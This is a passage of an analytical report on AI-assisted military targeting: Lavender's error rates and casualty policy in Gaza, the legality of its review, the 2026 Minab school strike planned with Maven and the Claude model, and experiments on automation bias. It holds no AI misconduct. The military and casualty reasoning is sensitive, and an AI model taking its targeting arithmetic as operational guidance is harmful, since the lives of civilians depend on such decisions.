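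|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everyone else | 97,000 | 873,000 | 970,000 |
| Total | 124,000 | 876,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 124,000 people the system marks, only 27,000 are militants, a precision of about 22 percent. The rest are marked by mistake because real targets are so rare, as with the missile-launcher detector.

The reported 90 percent is a precision, the share of marked names that were correct, because the intelligence staff sampled names that Lavender had already marked. An error rate of one marked name in ten, applied to 37,000 names, gives about 3,700 people marked wrongly. To reach the same precision in the invented population while still finding 27,000 militants, the classifier could mark only 3,000 of the 970,000 others, or one in 323. It would have to be far better than a system that classified 90 percent of each group correctly.

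There are good reasons to doubt that Lavender stayed that accurate. Officers later lowered the threshold, which would normally reduce precision, and the sources mention no second sample. The staff also tested for "affiliation" with Hamas, and a police officer or a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing. The sample size is not a reason for doubt, since 300 names would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points.

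The totals also cast doubt on the 90 percent accuracy figure. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, but +972 Magazine puts Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. Even if Hamas and Islamic Jihad together had 40,000 fighters, Lavender would have had to identify 83 percent of them, including junior members whom, according to B., Israel had not routinely tracked before the war. If there were 30,000 fighters and Lavender identified 80 percent of them, 13,000 of the 37,000 names, or 35 percent, were wrong. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the true error rate at the peak was probably above 10 percent.

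### Harm from errors and harm from policy

Even if Lavender had marked only real militants, the strikes would still have killed many civilians. An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas operative at home with ten civilians. If there were 1,000 such strikes and 10 percent of the names were wrong, the 900 strikes on real militants would kill 9,000 civilians. The 100 mistaken strikes would kill 1,100, including the men Lavender had wrongly marked. In this example, about 89 percent of the civilian deaths would come from strikes on correctly identified militants.

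Those deaths follow from decisions people made. After 7 October the IDF decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing for killing at home. It had previously reserved such attacks for senior commanders. Two sources said that it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks "really difficult" when whole families were home, and later rose again. He said that when the target was a battalion commander in December 2023, the officers knew they would kill more than 100 civilians. By comparison, an American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State said that his limit for low-level commanders was typically zero.

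The choice of weapon was also a human decision. Three sources said that the IDF used only unguided bombs on Lavender's junior targets, to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house. In other attacks the military purpose was in doubt, and better image recognition would not have prevented them. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of its first 2,687 targets were "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources said that the IDF bombed these mainly to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

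The software mattered because the old procedure, which had worked for a few dozen senior commanders, could not have handled tens of thousands of junior members. In his book, Sariel complains of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. That bottleneck had also limited how many homes the IDF could attack, whatever its rules allowed. Abraham names three causes of the deaths from airstrikes, each of which made the other two more destructive: the civilian casualties the IDF permitted, the attacks on homes and the use of AI to generate targets.

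Some officers defended the system. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger distort judgement, and a model that ranks people by fixed criteria could restrain an officer who wants revenge. But Lavender could have done this only if superiors had left the threshold unchanged when targets ran short.

Total casualty figures cannot separate these causes. Abraham reports in *83% of those killed in Gaza are civilians, per Israel's own data* that a classified Israeli database listed some 8,900 militants as dead by May 2025, which implies that at least 83 percent of the people killed were civilians. The figure contradicts Israeli officials, who had generally claimed one or two civilian deaths for each militant. But it covers ground fighting as well as air strikes, and would miss any militants whose deaths the IDF had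 not recorded. It is weak evidence about Lavender, though strong evidence about the conduct of the war as a whole.

### Whether such a review is lawful

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) applies the duty of precautions to Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as the press described them, without assuming the descriptions are accurate. Wolf objects that lawyers have concentrated on the officer at the end of the process, when decisions others made much earlier can put a civilian on the target list.

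Wolf divides the process into stages and argues that the duty applies at every one. Lawyers decide which class of people the force may attack, such as members of Hamas's military wing. Somebody selects a method for sorting people into that class and the traits to sort them by. The software and its users classify individuals, then identify and locate the person they mean to attack. On the reported facts, something went wrong at nearly every stage: the training data widened the class to include civil defence workers, the traits fitted many civilians, the threshold changed with demand, and a phone was used as a proxy for a person. A more attentive officer at the last stage could have corrected only some of these problems.

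According to Wolf, Israel answers that the targeting process should be judged as a whole, and that staff verify targets just as they would without AI. This is a good defence if analysts did examine each name independently, because the law does not forbid using software to decide where to look. Human Rights Watch agrees that these tools are not autonomous weapons and that the law permits attacks on valid military targets in their homes. But it concludes that if Israeli forces acted on the outputs without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians, they violated the laws of war and may have committed war crimes. It adds that the law presumes people are civilians, whereas scoring people for suspicion starts with a search for guilt across the whole population.

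The remaining disagreement is about how much checking was feasible. One officer argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so the IDF had to accept the software's margin of error. But the IDF had chosen to target every junior militant, and it had hundreds of people in its target division. If 300 of them had divided the 37,000 names and spent an hour on each, working ten hours a day, they would have finished in less than two weeks. An hour might not have been enough, and they had other work, but it is still hard to believe that 20 seconds was the most the IDF could manage. It could also have spent more time on the names just above the threshold, where errors were most likely.

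Fixed casualty limits raise a separate problem under the proportionality rule. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying on computed numbers can displace the contextual judgement the rule requires and make civilian harm seem normal. A limit of 20 can be lawful if it only determines which officer must approve a strike, since someone still has to decide whether 20 deaths would be excessive in that case. As the officers described it, the limit settled that question in advance, and the same limit applied to a battalion's newest recruit and its best bomb-maker.

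## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. US forces had planned the day's strikes with the Maven Smart System. The main error was in a database that still listed the building as part of a military base, although it had housed a school for about ten years. Many of Lavender's reported errors in Gaza, by contrast, came from a model that inferred who was a militant.

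### What Maven does and who approves

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven's successor also puts many kinds of data on one map, identifies the unit best placed to hit a target, and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this but can now choose a target and a way to attack it by clicking on one screen. After a strike, the system can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

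Officers are meant to review every target before anyone orders a strike, but for a fixed site such as a naval base, people do much of the checking years earlier. An official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialised analysts designate a building as a target under several layers of oversight, but that the entry may then go unreviewed until a strike is considered. Planners then use Maven to draw lists from the database and sort them, for example by distance or by the probability of destroying the target. Drawing on interviews with former military leaders, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that lawyers also examine Central Command's list, which has grown over decades. Reviewers check the chosen targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a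 strike.

Maven saves labour in choosing targets and matching them to weapons, but someone still has to find out what each building is for. People who praise Maven often say that 20 people can now do targeting work that took about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That claim goes back to the army exercises that Probasco studied, so it compares an exercise with a war. It also leaves out the people who build the database from which the 20 select targets. Albergotti puts their number in the thousands.

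### The pace of the campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the pace had steadied. Israel's bombing of Gaza averaged about 430 a day over its first 35 days, so only the first day's pace in Iran was exceptional.

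The 86-second interval between strikes does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because reviewers work in parallel and can start before the war. The United States also chose when to attack, so it could have allowed time for review. Officials have said only that the opening list of potential targets ran into the thousands. If it held 3,000 sites, and a reviewer needed 30 minutes per site to compare new satellite images with old ones and search the internet for what stands there, the work would take 1,500 hours. Fifty people could finish it in three ten-hour days. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, which gave reviewers an unusual load, but a force the size of the US military could still have done this check.

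US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan also notes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that a senior commander credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. It is less clear that hitting more targets brought the United States closer to winning. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

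### The attack

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. that Saturday, a school day in Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab asked parents by phone to collect their children. One father fetched his son straight away and heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, collected accounts that put the first missile at 11:16 or 11:20 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area.

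The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The evidence indicates that the missiles hit the school because planners had targeted it, although the base was close enough that a stray missile could have done so. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided munitions whose guidance had not failed. Amnesty International found that the weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the base. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post the building was on an American target list. A cruise missile has no pilot aboard who might have noticed children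 in the yard.

### Counting the dead

Published death tolls range from 152 to 182. Most of the differences come from when people counted and whom they included.

| Deaths | Origin of the figure | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | American press reports | Apparently 168 children plus 14 teachers |
| 175 | Iranian authorities, March | All the dead |
| 168 | Iranian state media, March | All the dead in most reports, only children in others |
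| 156 | Minab's prosecutor, April | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a foetus |
| 157 | Airwars, by June | People identified by name, 123 of them children |

KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives a death toll of 182, probably because of a misunderstanding. State media reported 168 deaths in total, but some outlets took this to mean children alone, and adding the teachers gave 182. The early totals were also uncertain because, according to a spokesman for an Iranian parliamentary commission, about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first due to the explosions. In April the prosecutor lowered the total from 168 to 156 after an investigation, but Iran's national football team still wore badges with the number 168 when it arrived at the World Cup.

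Airwars checked the prosecutor's names against independent sources. It at first confirmed 152 deaths, a number that still appears lower down in its record, and later raised its minimum to 157, with an upper limit of 168. The minimum of 157 is the best figure because it counts named people and does not depend on the Iranian government alone. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys.

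### How the entry went out of date

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years. Anyone who checked the building after 2016 could have found out that it was a school without secret intelligence.

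At least one American, an intelligence analyst, noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military database that planners used to choose targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg this for an investigation published in September 2026, which Калинин (2026) summarises in *Удар США по школе в Иране* for the Ukrainian news site Focus. An American official independently told the Associated Press much the same, and said that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

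The database therefore kept its old entry. Officers at Central Command later used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, to create the coordinates for the strike. The New York Times reported this in March as a preliminary finding of the military's investigation, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) quotes the report. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day.

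Out-of-date data are harder to catch than a classifier's mistakes. When computer vision labels a milk tanker as a missile launcher, an analyst looking at the same picture can disagree. In Minab, the picture showed a real building at the right coordinates, and only the description of its use was wrong. More data would not necessarily have helped. Bloomberg counts over 150 sources feeding into Maven, but radar and signals data from the area would mostly have confirmed that there was an active base next door. Only a source that recorded the building's use could have corrected the entry, and the analyst's note was in a separate system. Testing Maven with accurate data would not have revealed the problem either.

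### Warnings and misplaced expectations

Reports disagree about whether anyone knew that the data were old. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts telling users to recheck outdated intelligence. According to CNN's text, as carried by the American television station KEYT, senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", to supply targets for the start of the war. But Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven itself to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence.

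Both reports can be true if they describe different people. A senior commander may have waived the alerts in the database, while an officer later in the process saw the site in Maven without a warning and assumed that somebody had checked it. If so, each relied on a safeguard that the other had removed or never had. Or the alerts may have been so common that staff had stopped taking them seriously. Alerts on thousands of old entries do little to identify which one is wrong, though they do show that the whole list needs checking.

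Responsibility depends on which account is right. Staff who wrongly believed that software checked the age of its data made a mistake that training could have prevented, whereas commanders who read a warning and went ahead knowingly accepted a risk. CNN's account is more damaging, but like Bloomberg's it depends on anonymous officials who may want to shift the blame.

### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

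The Pentagon created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022, at the direction of Congress. One of its tasks was to update the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in 2025, he cut the office sharply and that work stopped, according to Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut such teams by about 90 percent overall. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site before the strike.

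These cuts removed the people most likely to find the error, but they did not cause it. The entry had been wrong since about 2016, and nobody corrected it in the years when the staff was larger. Bryant, a former Pentagon official, went somewhat too far when he told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. He also said that everyone at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there.

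How much those people could have done depends on the size of the list. With the same invented figures of 3,000 sites and 30 minutes each, a team of ten would have needed 15 ten-hour days, and one person 150. A larger team might still have missed the school without access to the target list or time to object, but one person could not have checked every site.

### What Claude did

Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a large language model (software that processes and writes text) made by Anthropic. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven with Claude "suggested hundreds of targets" for the campaign, with precise coordinates and an order of priority, according to a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran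 war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises relevant documents.

These descriptions are similar. If planners ask for a list of naval sites in southern Iran, a language model can turn the request into a database search, summarise the files it finds and rank the results. It would process the school in the same way as a real barracks if both were labelled military in the file. Claude could have exposed the error only if it had access to the analyst's note or the school's website and someone had asked it to look for contradictions.

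Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that Claude put the school on the list or ranked it. In March the military was examining whether AI models or data programs had contributed to the mistake, according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism. Claude was not the only language model in use. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government said it had used Elon Musk's model Grok for strikes on Iran while defending Musk's data centre in a lawsuit. The Pentagon has barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

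### Who or what was to blame

Officials told the New York Times in March that the mistake was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and called it human error. Albergotti agrees and argues that AI would probably have avoided it, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than analysts can. Software could plausibly do this, but someone had already spotted the school in 2019, so better detection alone might only have added a second correct report to a system that target planners did not see. Albergotti also wrote six months before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

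David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment, since the Pentagon has published no findings. He is probably right, because no report suggests that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. But a human final decision does not show that human control was effective, since the officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names also made final decisions. It matters more whether the person who approved the Minab strike had any information that could have led them to refuse.

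Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. This is a reasonable division of labour, because the DIA supplied the data, but it is less convincing as a defence of the product. Showing old descriptions and live radar tracks on one screen affects how much users trust both, and some users believed that the system checked for outdated data. Either Palantir or the Pentagon should have corrected that belief, and the Pentagon should also have decided what it wanted the software to check. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom request functions that would help protect civilians, so developers do not supply them.

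The writer Kevin Baker, as summarised by Common Dreams, blames the people who failed to update the database, those who designed Maven and those who made such systems central to their battle plans. On the available evidence, his account is more accurate than either "AI did it" or "a human made the call". The outdated database entry was the only cause without which the strike would not have happened. If CNN's sources are right, the decision to bypass the warnings was the worst failure, because it came last and the people who made it had been told of the risk. Trust in Maven helps explain why others did not catch the mistake afterwards.

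### Whether it could have happened without AI

The Minab strike could have happened without Maven, and something very similar did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials blamed outdated maps and databases that did not show the embassy's current address. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, calls the parallels with Minab uncanny. Lewis says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Staff can make such assumptions as easily with paper maps as with Maven.

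AI increased the number of strikes in which such an error could kill people. Suppose that one database entry in 200 is a civilian building wrongly listed as military. A force that strikes 100 entries without rechecking them has a 39 percent chance of hitting at least one such building. If it strikes 1,000, it should expect to hit five, and the chance of hitting none is below 1 percent. These figures are the same however accurate the software is. A force that carries out ten times as many strikes has to cut the share of wrong entries to a tenth to keep the expected number of such mistakes the same.

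AI also shortened the work during which someone might have noticed the error. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some of that time went into retyping and searching and was worth saving, but planners who had to open each file to compile a list at least had a chance of seeing its date. When software compiles the list, checking the dates has to be a separate step with its own staff and time. Before the war, the Pentagon had cut the staff who might have done it.

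AI could have made the strike more likely even if humans were to blame for it. The United States could have used Maven at the same speed with a verified database, or used the old database slowly enough for people to check it.

### The inquiries

Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment found within two weeks that the United States was at fault, and that the military opened a formal investigation. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command then kept the findings for further review. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by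 the 26th of that month. Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November, but the Pentagon had published nothing by 26 November. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

Public statements have been few and inconsistent. President Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us", and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report. Cooper denied that American munitions had hit 38 other damaged schools and health facilities in Iran, but Airwars (2026) notes that his denial did not cover Minab.

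A United Nations fact-finding mission, going further than any American body, found that an American air strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...". According to Human Rights Watch, a serious violation is a war crime if the people responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. An honest mistake about old data might not meet that standard, so the bypassed warnings could determine whether the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch argues that even without recklessness, the United States broke its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

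The Pentagon also left out part of its usual assessment. Within a week, analysts completed the first two stages, which covered whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the available intelligence. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director lost his job after that. Central Command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews. Other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran and could have used that information to look for more entries as old as the one for the school.

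## Experiments on whether people defer to machine advice about targets

The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a wrong classification, officers in Gaza reportedly approved names in about 20 seconds, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven to notice old data. These cases suggest that people defer to machines too readily, but they became known because something went wrong. Few people investigate cases where an officer rejected bad advice, or rejected good advice and let a real target go. In an experiment, researchers decide when the advice is wrong and count how often people follow it.

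Results range from machine advice having no measurable influence to participants reversing most of the decisions the machine disputed. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether participants could check the advice themselves.

### Two errors that trade off

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. In a hypothetical example, software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct. An officer who cannot tell which are correct accepts 80 percent of each kind, which means accepting 8 incorrect recommendations and rejecting 18 correct ones.

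| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice (90) | 72: correct use | 18: algorithm aversion |
| Incorrect advice (10) | 8: automation bias | 2: correct rejection |

If training makes the officer more trusting, so that they accept 90 percent of recommendations, they reject 9 good ones instead of 18 but accept 9 bad ones instead of 8. If training makes them more suspicious, so that they accept 50 percent, they accept 5 bad recommendations but reject 45 good ones. The officer can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

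Whether it is worse to accept wrong advice or to reject correct advice depends on what the software recommends. If it wrongly identifies a house as a target, accepting the advice may kill a family, whereas rejecting a correctly identified target may only delay an attack. But if it correctly labels an aircraft as civilian, rejecting the advice could kill the people on board.

### The West Point study

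*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The cadets were tested in May 2025, on the same task the public group had done in 2022.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, or 7 seconds in the harder rounds. They then received advice and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants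 received no advice.

The cadets switched in 6.5 percent of cases and the public in 11.6 percent. The rates in the paper's summary statistics are about twice as high, at 14 and 23 percent, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

Switching can be right or wrong, so the results for wrong advice are more informative. Kahn and colleagues looked only at the algorithm's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed. The public followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 percent) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent). Only about half of these 2,108 rounds contained wrong advice. In that half, the rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' rate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent), but the gap between the groups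 is unlikely to be chance.

The public and the cadets appeared to respond similarly to correct advice. The study classified 45.1 percent of the public's rounds and 44.4 percent of the cadets' as algorithm aversion, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The numbers do not support this well. If half of the advice was correct, participants rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is implausibly high. The study probably counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it. The totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with algorithmic advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice confirmed the first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their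 measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

The finding on automation bias still holds despite this problem. In practice the cadets were right more often than the public, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often and had more chances to mislead them.

### What training and experience changed

The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, averaging 0.41 against 0.25 on an index from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

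The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record than the matched public did. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference to the cadets. The matched public switched about equally often whatever the description.

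West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making decisions in combat, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably explains the result, though they say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The Army selects its cadets, and these volunteers received a little course credit for finishing the survey. They also scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing between "friendly" and "enemy". People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from any source. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

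The same analysis found no detectable effect of AI background on automation bias once it separated cadets from the public. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI would probably have made fewer of these mistakes within each group. The cadets' advantage may come from general military training, selection or motivation. They also took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had given many people practice in catching a machine's mistakes.

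### The nine-country study

The public sample came from a larger experiment by two of the same researchers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. People with the least AI background switched their answers 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and dropped to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

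Their main measure counted switches in either direction, so the curve does not show directly who made more mistakes. A smaller analysis does show this for people who had done badly in practice. The share of their switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased, so those with more background were better at telling good advice from bad. This analysis still compares people who already knew more about AI with people who knew less, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

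Other effects were modest. Harder rounds raised switching after the algorithm's advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by 1.7. People who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. A well-tested human analyst persuaded people slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm did, but people preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

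In the West Point study, the group that knew more about AI switched less, which fits the upper end of this curve but does not confirm its shape. The cadets also followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did in the earlier study, so surveys of the public are a poor guide to how officers behave. This undercuts an assumption made by Horowitz and Kahn, who had surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason why the people who make such identifications in real life would answer very differently.

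### When people cannot check the advice

Participants deferred far more in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). The first experiment had 135 participants, who were not soldiers. They saw eight photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

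The robot disagreed at random in half of the trials. When it did, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent. They had some sense of when to resist, since their accuracy would have dropped to about 46 percent if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often. Average confidence in the first answer was 66 percent among participants who kept it and 49 percent among those who reversed it.

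An Australian experiment, by contrast, found no clear evidence that people defer to machine advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The cadets controlled a remote gun and could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software. What the stranger was holding strongly affected the cadets' decisions in some clips, but neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference. With only 81 participants, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

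The Australian cadets could see for themselves whether a man held a rifle or a camera, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image. The West Point task lies in between, because cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide, but only for a few seconds. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the chance to check explains the results, but this explanation fits Holbrook's finding that less confident people deferred more. It also suggests that an officer watching live video is relatively well protected against a wrong label, while one who sees only a name with a score, or a building with a description from a database, may have nothing to compare it with.

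Time pressure could make this worse, but the evidence is limited. In the aircraft task, the rounds with less time also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of reduced visibility. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did make its effects more severe.

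### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest experimental study of military personnel suggests that they are averse to machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which researchers tested a close replica of a real targeting system on Israeli personnel. There were 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.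 The researchers found no automation bias.

This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but the West Point study addressed a different question. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, sets out a comparison between two sources of intelligence. If officers approved 80 percent of strikes proposed by analysts and 70 percent of those proposed by software, they would count as averse to the software but might still be approving most of its mistakes. The result is therefore compatible with the reports from Gaza, because officers can trust software less than a colleague and still check neither properly.

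Surveys of attitudes also show some caution. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that American service members question the merits of working in teams with AI and that their trust depends on a system's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied trust among officers at two American war colleges using a conjoint experiment, which asks people to judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. Officers' answers about a hypothetical system may be a poor guide to what they do with a real one, especially when they are tired.

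### What the experiments can show about war

Participants in these studies were not in danger, and their mistakes killed nobody. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results, because fear might make people accept any advice, or the thought of killing civilians might make them check it more carefully. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that the people below were civilians than one that they were enemies, so even simulated killing had some effect on their decisions.

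Other features of the experiments probably led them to understate automation bias. In the aircraft and drone tasks, people had to commit to an answer before they received the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the software's label along with the image. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and participants saw it for only ten or twelve rounds, whereas a fielded system may be right for months before it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Users of a system that works well in most conditions may therefore be less prepared for the conditions in which it fails.

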